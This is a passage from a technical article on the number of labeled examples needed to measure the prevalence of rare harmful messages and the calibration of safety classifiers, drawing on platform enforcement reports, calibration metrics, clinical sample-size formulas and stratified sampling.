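| 0.1 | −2.2 | 30 | 3 | 2% to 27% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 14% to 79% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |

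## Why rare harmful classes need so many labels

In the sample of 1,000 messages above, the 900 labels at a score of 0.001 leave the harm rate at that score uncertain by a factor of about 200. The nine labels at a score of 0.5 leave the rate there uncertain by a factor of less than six, because four of the nine messages are harmful, compared with only one of the 900. When harm is rare, the precision of an estimated harm rate depends mainly on the number of harmful messages in the sample, and more labels help only because they include more harmful messages.

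### Events as the unit of precision

Suppose n random labels contain k events, so the estimated harm rate is k/n. Dividing its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), by the true rate p gives the relative standard error, √((1 − p)/(np)). If p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, and np is just the expected number of events, so

95% relative error ≈ 1.96/√k.

The relative margin of error is about ±20% with 100 events and ±10% with 400. The table shows how many randomly chosen examples must be labeled, on average, to find that many events.

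| Prevalence | 10 events (±62%) | 100 events (±20%) | 400 events (±10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

With very few events, the confidence interval extends further above the estimate than below it. Ten events in 1,000 labels give an estimate of 1% and an exact 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, so the true rate could be about half the estimate or nearly twice as high.

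Rare classes need more labels because the margin of error is larger relative to the rate being estimated. With 1,000 labels, the margin is 3.1 percentage points at a prevalence of 50%, or about 6% of the rate. At a prevalence of 1%, the margin falls to 0.6 points, but that is 60% of the rate. An operator who expects 10,000 harmful messages per million could therefore have 16,000, a difference large enough to matter to the operator.

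Pinterest plans its measurements in a similar way. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Their formula for the required sample size is 1.96²θ/h², where θ is the expected prevalence and h is the margin of error. If the margin is a fixed fraction r of the prevalence, the expected number of violations in the sample is 1.96²/r², whatever the prevalence. They advise teams setting up a new measurement to run a pilot and count the violations it finds, because "the positive count is the binding quantity for rare policies".

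The same reasoning applies to each score separately. In the running example, estimating the harm rate to within ±20% takes about 11,000 random labels for messages scored 0.5 but about 158,000 for messages scored 0.01. Messages scored 0.01 are seven times as common, but they include only 600 harmful messages per million, against 4,375 for those scored 0.5. (The higher score also needs only half as many events, because 1 − p is 0.5 there.)

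### How rare harmful content is

Social media platforms publish some of the best prevalence figures, measured as shares of all content views. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content received 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and 0.14% to 0.15% on Instagram. Adult nudity and sexual activity received 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views. YouTube (2021) reported that 0.16% to 0.18% of its views went to videos that broke any of its policies.

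The most severe categories are even rarer. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (2019) gives only an upper limit of 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda, child nudity and sexual exploitation, suicide and self-injury, and regulated goods. Facebook's samples of views often contained too few violations to estimate how common they were, and sometimes contained none.

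These figures describe what people saw after the platforms had already removed a lot of content, and Meta's figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct (*Prevalence*, 2025). Harm could be more or less common in messages to a chatbot. Still, the figures suggest that the lower rows of the table are realistic for single categories of harm, and the running example's 1% is high by comparison.

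Prevalence can also change quickly. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* puts the prevalence of violent content on Facebook at 0.06% to 0.07% at the end of 2024 and about three times that in mid-2026. Part of the increase may come from measurement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rises largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how samples were labeled. A labeling plan based on an old prevalence figure could produce far more or far fewer events than expected.

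The narrow ranges in these reports imply a lot of labeling. Meta's ranges are 95% intervals, so a range of 0.20% to 0.21% means a relative error of about ±2.4%. If those endpoints are exact, that precision requires about 6,500 events, which means labeling more than 3 million randomly sampled items. If the interval was twice as wide before rounding, it would still require about 800,000. Meta needs fewer labels for some violation types because it samples more heavily where violations are more likely.

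### When no harmful messages turn up

A sample with no events still provides an upper limit on the harm rate, though it can't provide an estimate of relative error. If the true harm rate is p, the chance that n random labels contain no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So if n labels contain no events, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

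A random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would give an upper limit of 0.04%, like the one Facebook reported in 2019. One violation in the same sample would raise it to 0.06%. This helps explain why Meta cautions that when it can report only an upper limit, a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point may not reflect a real change.

The rule sets a minimum number of labels for checking low scores. Confirming that messages scored 0.001 are harmful no more than 0.1% of the time requires labeling 3,000 such messages and finding none harmful. The table shows how the upper limit on the harmful rate rises if some are harmful.

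| Events in 3,000 labels | 95% upper limit on harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.57% |

But a correct score would almost always fail this check. If exactly 0.1% of the messages are harmful, 3,000 labels contain three events on average and have only a 5% chance of containing none. A score is likely to pass only if the true rate is much lower than the score. If the true rate is 0.01%, for example, the score passes 74% of the time. A sample with no events would then be evidence both that the messages are safe enough and that their score is too high.

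The operator has to allow some margin above 0.1%, because no sample, however large, can reliably show that a rate is at most 0.1% when it is exactly 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1% and the operator accepts a rate of up to 0.2%, then 10,000 labels at this score have about an 80% chance of bringing the upper limit below 0.2%.

In the running example, if the harm rate among messages scored 0.001 were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, there would be 900 more harmful messages per million, nearly as many as there are at a score of 0.9. If a random sample of 1,000 labeled messages included 900 with a score of 0.001 and none of those were harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate at that score would still be 0.33%. That allows for 3,000 harmful messages per million, where the scores predict 900.

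### Why overall ECE hides errors on rare classes

When harm is rare, safe messages dominate ECE's weighted average, which limits how much missed harm can contribute. The average amount by which scores fall short of the true harm rates can't exceed the average harm rate, which is the prevalence. This is why a classifier that scores every message 0 has a true calibration error of only 1% on the running example's traffic. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its error would be only 0.1%, which would look excellent by the usual standards for ECE. (Scores that are too high have no such limit.)

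Sampling noise shrinks too as harm becomes rarer, but more slowly. From the formula for the noise floor, it follows that with M bins and k expected events, the floor is at most about

0.8 × √(M/k) × prevalence.

The noise floor of ECE relative to prevalence therefore also depends on the number of events. With five bins, guaranteeing a noise floor of at most a tenth of the prevalence takes about 320 events, or 32,000 random labels in the running example.

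Matsubara and colleagues show the problem of scale in a simulation. They trained one model on data with 50% prevalence and another on data with 1% prevalence, then tested each on 6,000 new examples, sometimes with a different prevalence. The table gives the ECE with ten bins and the TCE, which is the percentage of scores that fail their binomial test.

| Prevalence in training | Prevalence in test | ECE | TCE |
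|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.38% | 7% |
| 50% | 40% | 9.63% | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.17% | 3% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.39% | 92% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.94% | 96% |

When the prevalence doubles, the model trained at 1% prevalence predicts only half of the positive cases, but its ECE is almost the same as the calibrated model's at 50% prevalence. The calibrated model's ECE there is nearly all noise, because the noise floor with ten bins and 6,000 labels is about 1.3%. The fault did raise the ECE to eight times that of the calibrated model at 1% prevalence. An analyst who calculated the noise floor for the model's own scores would therefore notice the problem, but one who applied a general standard, such as an ECE below 2%, would miss it.

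Matsubara and colleagues also trained five kinds of model on each of nine imbalanced datasets and one balanced one. On an imbalanced dataset of web pages, four of the five models had an ECE below 1%, but 40% to 71% of their scores failed the test. On an abalone dataset, most scores fell into a single equal-width bin, so ECE mostly compared the average score with the prevalence. It ranked a random forest as the best calibrated model, whereas TCE and an ECE with equal-mass bins both favored a neural network.

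TCE still needs enough events. In another simulation, a model trained at a prevalence of 50% and tested at 40% had a TCE of 14% with 600 test examples and 96% with 6,000, although its miscalibration was the same. With 6,000 examples, a model trained at 4% and tested at 2% had a TCE of only 57%, even though its scores were about twice as high as they should have been, a much larger relative error than the first model's. A low TCE for a rare class may just mean that there were too few events to reject anything.

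### Class-wise ECE and its sample problem

Many safety classifiers give a separate score for each category of harm. Class-wise ECE measures calibration in each category and takes the average. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, define the population version for K classes as

(1/K) Σ E|P(Y = k | Sₖ) − Sₖ|,

where Sₖ is the score for class k. In practice, analysts estimate each class's error with bins, as for ordinary ECE.

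Class-wise ECE adds nothing for a classifier that only separates harmful messages from harmless ones. If a score of 0.3 should have been 0.4, the probability of "safe" should have been 0.6 instead of 0.7, so the gap is the same for both classes. With several categories, class-wise ECE keeps the common ones from dominating the final average. But within each category, the average still covers all messages, nearly all of which don't belong to that category, so the same limit on missed harm applies.

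This can make rare classes look better calibrated than common ones. In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) tested four models that identify the bird species in a recording. For two of the models, ECE rose steadily with the number of examples of a species, so the rarest species seemed best calibrated. They call this surprising, but the limit on missed harm offers an explanation. Both models' scores were almost always too low, so a species' error could hardly exceed its prevalence.

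Combining datasets had a similar effect. One of these two models had an ECE of 0.92% on all the recordings together, but 1.37% to 22.46% on the individual datasets. Adding recordings from places where a species doesn't live lowers its prevalence, and probably its ECE, without improving the scores where the species does live.

One remedy is to divide each category's error by its prevalence, which Panchenko and colleagues remark would seem more natural than equal weights. A classifier that always gives a score of 0 would then have an error of 100% in every category. But this also magnifies the noise by the same factor. With 100 events and 15 bins, the noise floor could be as high as 31% of the prevalence.

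Even without this weighting, Panchenko and colleagues ran short of examples on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. Splitting its 10,000 test images into five parts for cross-validation leaves 2,000 images in each part, or about 200 per class. Most scores are close to 0 or 1, so most bins are nearly empty and the class-wise ECE is hard to interpret. For this reason, they began their comparison of recalibration methods with artificial data, using 30,000 test examples for five classes. If 1% of the messages in a sample of 2,000 were harmful, the sample would contain only 20 harmful messages, about a tenth as many as each class has in one part of the CIFAR-10 test set.

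### A guarantee that failed for the minority class

The shortage of events also affects guarantees about decisions based on scores. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) studied 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court had found a violation in about 90% of them. The system decided cases automatically when it was confident and sent the rest to a human. Saka set a separate confidence threshold for each class, aiming to keep the error rate on automatic decisions below 5%, and allowed each guarantee to fail 5% of the time.

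Saka repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of the data, using half the cases to choose the thresholds and half to check them. The guarantee for the majority class failed in 1.5% of the splits, but the one for the minority class failed in 46%. The automatic decisions were 96.8% accurate overall, so overall accuracy did not reveal this problem.

The 1,000 cases were too few because each half contained only about 51 from the minority class. By the rule of three, confirming that an error rate is below 5% takes about 60 cases with no errors, so even 51 correct cases wouldn't have been enough. If the true error rate were 2.5%, a reliable check would take about 400 minority cases in the half that sets the thresholds, or nearly 8,000 cases in the whole dataset at the same class balance.

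### Claims about many harm categories

Showing that a classifier is calibrated for every category of harm requires enough labeled examples of each. Suppose each harmful message in the running example falls into exactly one of four categories. The table shows how much we could learn about each category from a random sample of 10,000 labeled messages.

| Category | Prevalence | Expected events | 95% relative error | Random labels for 100 events |
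|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.5% | 50 | ±28% | 20,000 |
| Violence | 0.3% | 30 | ±36% | 33,000 |
| Self-harm | 0.15% | 15 | ±51% | 67,000 |
| Weapons | 0.05% | 5 | ±88% | 200,000 |
| All harm | 1% | 100 | ±20% | 10,000 |

If the labelers check each message for every kind of harm, the same sample can serve all four categories, so it only needs to be large enough for the rarest one. Here, making a claim about each category requires labeling 20 times as many random messages as making one about harm in general. An operator can reduce this number by seeking out likely examples of the rare categories, but each category still needs its own events.

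Requiring all four intervals to hold at once further raises the number of labels needed. As with the joint intervals for a reliability diagram, each interval needs a higher confidence level, in this case 98.75%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.50. Each category then needs about 160 events for a relative error of ±20%, and the total rises to about 325,000 random labels. The rule of three also changes when it covers several categories. If ten categories each have no events in n labels, the upper limit that holds for all of them together is 5.3/n instead of 3/n.

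Separate estimates for each language, country or type of user divide the harmful examples further. Pinterest's system uses one daily sample to estimate prevalence by country, content age and where on the platform people saw the content. Sharing a sample saves labels, but the precision for each group still depends on how many harmful examples it contains. If the running example's traffic were split evenly among ten languages, finding 100 weapons-related messages in each would take about 2 million random labels.

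## Sample size calculations from clinical prediction research

Medical researchers have studied how much data a calibration estimate needs for longer than safety classifier researchers have. A clinical prediction model gives each patient a probability of some outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years. Before doctors rely on the model, researchers test its probabilities on new patients, which they call external validation. To choose the sample size for this test, they first used fixed rules for the number of events, meaning patients who have the outcome. They later replaced these rules with calculations for each model.

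Most of these calculations concern two measures of calibration. The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events observed divided by the number the scores predict, so a ratio of 0.8 means 20% fewer events occurred than predicted. The calibration slope comes from a regression of outcomes on the log-odds of the scores. It is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 if the scores are too extreme.

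### The rule of 100 events

The best-known rule is to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and it comes from a 2005 study by Vergouwe and colleagues. According to *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021), they estimated how many patients were needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change in performance, such as a change of 0.1 in the c-statistic (the probability that a random event has a higher score than a random non-event). The rule was therefore meant for detecting changes of a given size and doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of calibration.

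In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested how precisely samples of different sizes estimate a model's performance. They used the records of more than 2 million patients from 364 British general practices and six published models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. For each model, they drew 10,000 random samples at each of 12 sizes, ranging from 5 to 1,000 events. Every sample had the same share of events as the full data, between 2.7% and 5.4% depending on the model. They treated the results on the full data as the truth and measured how far the sample results differed from them.

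Collins and colleagues found that with 50 events, the calibration slope was within 2% of the true value on average. Individual samples still varied a lot, and estimating the slope precisely took considerably more events than estimating the c-statistic. Calibration curves were even harder to estimate. One model overstated high risks, which was partly visible in samples with more than 100 events, but the full extent wasn't visible even with 1,000. Two other models behaved similarly, while 100 events were enough for the remaining three. They recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more. Their work and a 2016 study by Van Calster and colleagues are the usual sources for a second rule, that a flexible calibration curve requires 200 events and 200 non-events.

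### The case against a fixed number

An estimate can be right on average and still be too noisy to use. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) show this with a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that 22% of the patients had. They simulated patients for whom the model was perfectly calibrated and measured the average width of the 95% confidence intervals.

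| Patients | Events | Width for slope | Width for observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 922 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With 100 events, a typical interval for the calibration slope would run from about 0.8 to 1.2, which is too wide to tell whether the scores are sound or clearly too extreme. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.2 took 2,430 patients and 531 events. Estimating the c-statistic with an interval width of 0.1 took only 85 events, so a study large enough to measure how well a model separates patients with and without the event can be far too small to measure its calibration.

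The number of events needed also varies from model to model. In Snell and colleagues' other simulations, about 400 events gave a slope width of 0.2 when the outcome was rare and the scores were widely spread. When the scores were tightly bunched, even 500 events gave a width of more than 1.

In the running example, finding 100 events requires labeling about 10,000 random examples. By the formulas below, the slope's interval would then be about 0.21 wide, narrower than the rule gives for the thrombosis model. But total harm would still be uncertain by about a fifth in either direction, as in the previous section.

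### A formula for the ratio

*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) replaces the rules with formulas. The analyst chooses an acceptable interval width, and the formula gives the number of patients needed.

For the observed-to-expected ratio, let O be the number of events among N labels, E the number the scores predict and φ the prevalence. Small changes in a logarithm are relative changes, so if we treat E as fixed, the standard error (SE) of ln(O/E) is just the relative standard error of a harm rate from the previous section:

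SE(ln(O/E)) = √((1 − φ) / (Nφ)).

Solving for N gives

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²).

A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so a width of 0.2 on the log scale requires a standard error of 0.051. The interval around a ratio of 1 then runs from about 0.90 to 1.11. At the running example's prevalence of 1%, this precision requires labeling about 38,000 randomly drawn examples, of which about 380 would be events.

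That figure is conservative because E varies from sample to sample. A sample with many high-scoring messages will have more predicted events and usually more actual ones, so part of the chance variation cancels. Accounting for this means replacing φ(1 − φ) with the Brier score, which is 0.0065 for the calibrated version, and reduces the requirement to about 25,000 labels.

### A formula for the slope

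The slope β comes from fitting a logistic regression to the labels,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βL,

where L is the log-odds of the score and p is the true probability of harm. If the classifier is calibrated, α = 0 and β = 1.

The precision of the fit depends on how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as α and β move away from their best values. Each label contributes Y(α + βL) − ln(1 + exp(α + βL)) to the log-likelihood. Differentiating twice and changing the sign gives three averages over the population:

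- I₁ = average of p(1 − p)
- I₂ = average of L × p(1 − p)
- I₃ = average of L² × p(1 − p).

These are the entries of the information matrix for one label. Multiplying the matrix by N and inverting it gives the variances of the estimates, and the entry for the slope leads to

SE(β) = √(I₁ / (N(I₁I₃ − I₂²))).

For the running example, each score contributes its share of traffic times the relevant quantity.

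| Score | L | p(1 − p) | L × p(1 − p) | L² × p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.0009 | −0.0062 | 0.0429 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.0006 | −0.0027 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.0027 | −0.0059 | 0.0130 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0022 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Total | | 0.0065 | −0.0146 | 0.0690 |

A 95% confidence interval of width 0.3 for the calibration slope corresponds to a standard error of 0.0765. The formula then gives a sample size of about 4,700 randomly sampled labeled examples, of which about 47 would be harmful. A width of 0.2 requires about 10,700 examples.

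Riley and colleagues suggest assuming a true slope of 1 when planning, partly because this usually gives the larger sample size. In one of their examples, assuming a slope of 0.8 lowered the requirement from 9,835 patients to 7,632.

### The covid-19 example

In a later guide, Riley and colleagues apply the formulas to the covid-19 model whose simulated calibration curves varied widely with 100 patients. About 43% of patients deteriorate. They set a target confidence interval width for each measure, calculate the sample size needed to reach it, and take the largest as the minimum for the study.

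| Measure | Target width | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| c-statistic | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients. A fourth measure, the benefit of decisions based on the model, needs at most 407. The text gives the target width for the ratio as 0.22, but the printed code has 0.12. The published figure of 423 patients for the ratio matches 0.22. A width of 0.12 would require about 1,400 patients, so the ratio would determine the size of the study instead of the slope.

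The choice of interval width is subjective, and few people know intuitively what a slope interval of 0.3 means. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend simulating 100 or 200 datasets of the planned size and plotting all their calibration curves together. With 949 patients, the observed risk for most predicted risks varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between curves. Narrowing the slope interval to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and only reduce the variation to 5 to 10 points, so they thought the larger sample was hard to justify. Following the rule of 100 events would leave a spread of 20 to 25 points.

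### Why the ratio needs more labels when harm is rare

In the covid-19 study, estimating the slope takes more than twice as many patients as estimating the ratio, whereas in the running example the ratio takes eight times as many labels as the slope. Part of the difference comes from the targets, but with a width of 0.2 for both measures, the running example still requires 38,000 labels for the ratio and 10,700 for the slope. At the same widths, the thrombosis model requires 1,379 patients for the ratio and 2,430 for the slope.

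The slope formula can be rewritten to show why. It is equivalent to

SE(β) = 1 / √(N × I₁ × V),

where V is the variance of the log-odds when each message counts in proportion to p(1 − p). A slope is easier to measure when the points are far apart, and V measures how far apart they are. It is about 1.2 for the thrombosis model and 5.6 for the running example, whose scores run from 0.001 to 0.9. Rare harm lowers I₁ and so makes the slope harder to estimate, but the wide spread of scores makes up for much of this. The ratio gets no such help, because its formula depends only on prevalence. Going from the thrombosis model to the running example multiplies the requirement for the ratio by 28 and the requirement for the slope by only 4.4.

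Calculations by Pavlou and colleagues show the same effect at a fixed prevalence of 10%. As the c-statistic rises from 0.64 to 0.80, the number of events needed for a slope width of about 0.6 falls from 202 to 51. The number needed to measure the overall level of the scores (here, the regression intercept with the slope fixed at 1) rises only from 51 to 58.

One published example with a rare outcome seems to contradict this because it uses a looser target for the ratio. Riley and colleagues plan a study of a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which happens to 1.8% of patients, and find that estimating the ratio requires 909 patients and estimating the slope requires 9,835. They accept an interval for the ratio from 0.62 to 1.62 because even the upper limit means an absolute risk only 1.1 percentage points higher than predicted. With an interval width of 0.2 on the log scale,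 estimating the ratio would require about 21,000 patients. The looser target may suit a doctor advising one patient, but an operator who used it to estimate total harm would get a range whose top is 2.6 times its bottom.

The slope requires fewer labels, but its estimate is sensitive to a few harmful messages with low scores. In the running example, more than half of the slope's precision comes from messages scored 0.001. A sample of 4,700 labels would include only about four harmful messages at that score, and each additional one would lower the estimated slope by about 0.03. The formula assumes a sample large enough for this chance variation to average out, so an estimate that depends on so few events needs checking by simulation.

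### Errors that both summaries miss

A ratio of 1 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee calibration. Errors that cancel in the total don't affect the ratio, and the slope stays the same under any error that multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor at every score. The table gives the values we would get with unlimited labels for several versions of the running example.

| Version | Ratio | Slope |
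|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Faulty, with the missing harm moved to messages scored 0.1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| True odds of harm half the stated odds at every score | 0.63 | 1 |
| Harm rates of 9%, 57% and 66% at scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

In the last version, both summaries are perfect even though messages scored 0.9 are harmful only 66% of the time. Per million messages, there are 300 fewer harmful ones than predicted at a score of 0.9, 600 more at 0.5 and 300 fewer at 0.1. These differences add up to zero, so the ratio is 1. The shortfalls at 0.9 and 0.1 are the same size and equally far from the middle score, so the fitted line doesn't tilt.

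Riley and colleagues call the two summaries the bare minimum for this reason, and recommend adding a calibration curve. They also warn that measuring calibration precisely within a range of scores takes a larger sample. The 4,700 random labels that are enough for the slope would include about 41 messages scored 0.5, so the estimate of their harm rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The same labels would include only about six messages scored 0.9, and even the 38,000 labels for the ratio would include only about 48.

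For the faulty version, though, the slope's interval with 4,700 random labels would typically run from about 0.68 to 0.94, which excludes 1. The slope detects the fault with fewer labels than most of the earlier measures because it measures one particular pattern, scores that are too extreme, and this fault happens to resemble that pattern.

### A simulation for any score distribution

The slope formula requires the distribution of the scores, and a poor guess can make the calculated sample size much too small. The heart valve model's log-odds look roughly normal in a published histogram, with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Riley and colleagues calculated a sample size of 4,555 from that normal curve, less than half of the 9,835 they calculated from a slightly skewed curve. The normal curve implied that 5% of valves would fail, but the true figure was 1.8%. They therefore advise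 checking that the assumed distribution implies the expected prevalence.

Medical researchers often have to reconstruct this distribution from published summaries. The operator of a safety classifier can measure it directly by running the classifier on a large sample of real traffic, which requires no labels.

With those scores, the operator can follow the simulation method that Snell and colleagues propose, which works for a score distribution of any shape:

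1. Convert the scores to log-odds.
2. Choose values for α and β. The natural starting point is 0 and 1, which means a calibrated classifier.
3. Choose a target width for the interval around each measure.
4. Choose a starting sample size N.
5. Draw N scores at random, calculate each message's probability of harm from α and β, and label it harmful with that probability.
6. Calculate each measure and its 95% interval from the simulated labels.
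7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 about 500 times.
8. Average the widths of the intervals.
9. Raise or lower N and repeat from step 5, until N is the smallest size that meets every target.

Snell and colleagues suggest starting at N = 100, but in the running example, more than a third of samples that size would contain no harmful messages. In those samples, the log ratio is undefined and the slope can't be fitted. The sample size calculated from the formulas is a better starting point.

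The method also works for measures without a convenient formula, such as the harm rate among blocked messages or a debiased calibration error. An operator who suspects a particular fault can simulate it in step 5 by setting the harm rate at each score directly, then count how often the planned sample would reveal it.

If the distribution of scores is unknown, Pavlou and colleagues offer a shortcut that needs only the prevalence and the c-statistic, C. For a true slope of 1, it is

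N = (1 / SE²) × (1 / (2φ(1 − φ)z²) + 2),

where z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability C. The formula assumes that the log-odds follow two normal curves with equal variance, one for events and one for non-events. In their simulations it worked well for c-statistics up to about 0.8 but gave sample sizes as much as 40% too small at 0.9. The running example has a c-statistic of 0.94, and the shortcut gives about 3,900 labels for a slope width of 0.3, compared with 4,700 from the full calculation. Many safety classifiers separate harmful from harmless messages well enough to cause the same problem. For such cases, Pavlou and colleagues recommend calculating the averages in the information matrix numerically.

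### Allowing for uncertain inputs

All of these calculations treat the prevalence and the model's performance as known, although the study is meant to measure them. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) replace each fixed input with a probability distribution. Thousands of times, they draw a value for each input, simulate a study with those values, and record the widths of its intervals. The analyst can then choose a sample size that meets the target width in, say, 90% of the simulated studies instead of only on average.

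They applied this to the covid-19 model, with slightly different inputs from those of Riley and colleagues. The conventional calculation gave 1,056 patients, and requiring 90% assurance raised this to 1,181. The increase is small because earlier data from eight regions had already narrowed down the prevalence and the slope. An operator with a new classifier and only a rough idea of the prevalence would need a larger increase. If the true prevalence in the running example were 0.5% instead of 1%, estimating the ratio would take about 76,000 labels instead of 38,000.

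Another source of uncertainty is the data used to build the model. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) examine a model of deaths after a heart attack, built on 1,231 patients and tested on 1,717 others. The estimated slope was 1.13, with a conventional interval of 0.91 to 1.34. When they allowed for the different models that other training samples could have produced, the interval became 0.67 to 1.58. Variation between those models accounted for 78% of the total variance. The conventional interval is right for a claim about the one classifier in use, but a claim that the same training method will produce a calibrated classifier next time needs the wider one. Labeling more test messages would narrow that interval only slightly.

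### Labels for a decision

The other recent approach estimates how much a larger sample would improve a decision, rather than setting a target width. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) defines the value of perfect information as the average benefit lost by not knowing whether using the model does more good than harm. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) extends this to studies of limited size, where the value of a sample is the average amount by which it improves the decision.

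In the covid-19 case, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that increasing the sample from 522 patients to 1,181 would improve the expected benefit by only 8.8%. With 522 patients, simulated calibration curves were also accurate to within about 10 percentage points at most risks. The team therefore dropped the target for the slope and recommended 522 patients instead of 1,181.

Suppose the operator from the first section, who counts missed harm twice as much as a wrongful block, thinks there is a 20% chance that the classifier is the faulty version and otherwise trusts it. Without more information, the operator does better to block messages scored 0.5. But if the classifier is faulty, blocking them is worse than letting them through by 0.25 wrongful blocks per message. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 wrongful blocks per message with this score, or about 440 per million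 messages of traffic.

With 50 labeled messages that scored 0.5, the best rule is to stop blocking if 16 or fewer are harmful. This would detect the faulty version 90% of the time and wrongly flag the calibrated one less than 1% of the time, which captures about 84% of the value of perfect information. Fifty labels are far fewer than any of the precision targets require, but they can be used only for this one question, and they all have to come from messages with a score of 0.5. A random sample would need about 5,700 labels to include that many.

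## Choosing which messages to label

In a random sample, most labels go to messages that have little bearing on the calibration claim being checked. Suppose an operator wants to check that messages scored 0.9 are harmful 90% of the time. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 labels on messages with that score. In the running example, only one message in 800 scores 0.9, so a random sample would need about 110,000 labels to include that many. Because scoring doesn't require labels, the operator can instead score a large batch of traffic, group the messages by score, and draw messages to label from each group separately.

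### Stratified sampling

Statisticians call this stratified sampling and call the groups strata. The operator draws messages at random within each stratum, so the fraction of sampled messages that are harmful is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate at that score. Compared with sampling at random from all traffic, the number of labels needed for one stratum falls by a factor of one over its share of traffic. That factor is 800 for a score of 0.9 and 114 for 0.5, but only 1.1 for 0.001.

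Figures for the whole population need weights. If stratum h makes up a share wₕ of traffic, and a fraction ȳₕ of its nₕ labeled messages are harmful, then

estimated prevalence = Σ wₕȳₕ, with variance Σ wₕ²pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ.

ECE must be calculated with the same weights, rather than with each score's share of the labeled sample. If the operator labels 200 messages at each of the faulty version's five scores, the unweighted ECE gives the gaps of 25 and 45 points a weight of one fifth each, so it is at least 14% on average, while the true calibration error is 0.275%.

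For a fixed number of labels, the variance of the estimated prevalence is lowest when nₕ is proportional to wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), because one more label would then reduce the variance equally in every stratum. This rule is called Neyman allocation. The true harm rates are unknown, so the operator starts with the scores as guesses. A bad guess wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate. The table compares three ways of allocating 1,000 labels in the calibrated running example.

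| | Random | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels at 0.001 | 900 | 200 | 590 |
| Labels at 0.01 | 60 | 200 | 124 |
| Labels at 0.1 | 30 | 200 | 187 |
| Labels at 0.5 | 9 | 200 | 91 |
| Labels at 0.9 | 1 | 200 | 8 |
| 95% margin for harm rate at 0.5 | ±33 points | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| 95% margin for total harm | ±62% | ±43% | ±30% |

Neyman allocation makes 1,000 labels as good as about 4,300 random ones for estimating total harm. But it assigns only eight labels to messages scored 0.9, because those messages contribute little to the total. An operator who mainly wants to check the alarms would do better to label equal numbers of messages at each score level.

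The best allocation for ECE is in between. Its noise floor adds up standard errors instead of variances, so it is lowest when nₕ is proportional to the two-thirds power of wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). With 1,000 labels, this allocation assigns 463 to the lowest score and 26 to the highest, which lowers the floor from 0.41% to 0.23%. It takes about 690 labels to lower the floor to 0.275%, the faulty version's true error, compared with 2,300 labels chosen at random.

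### The cost of uneven weights

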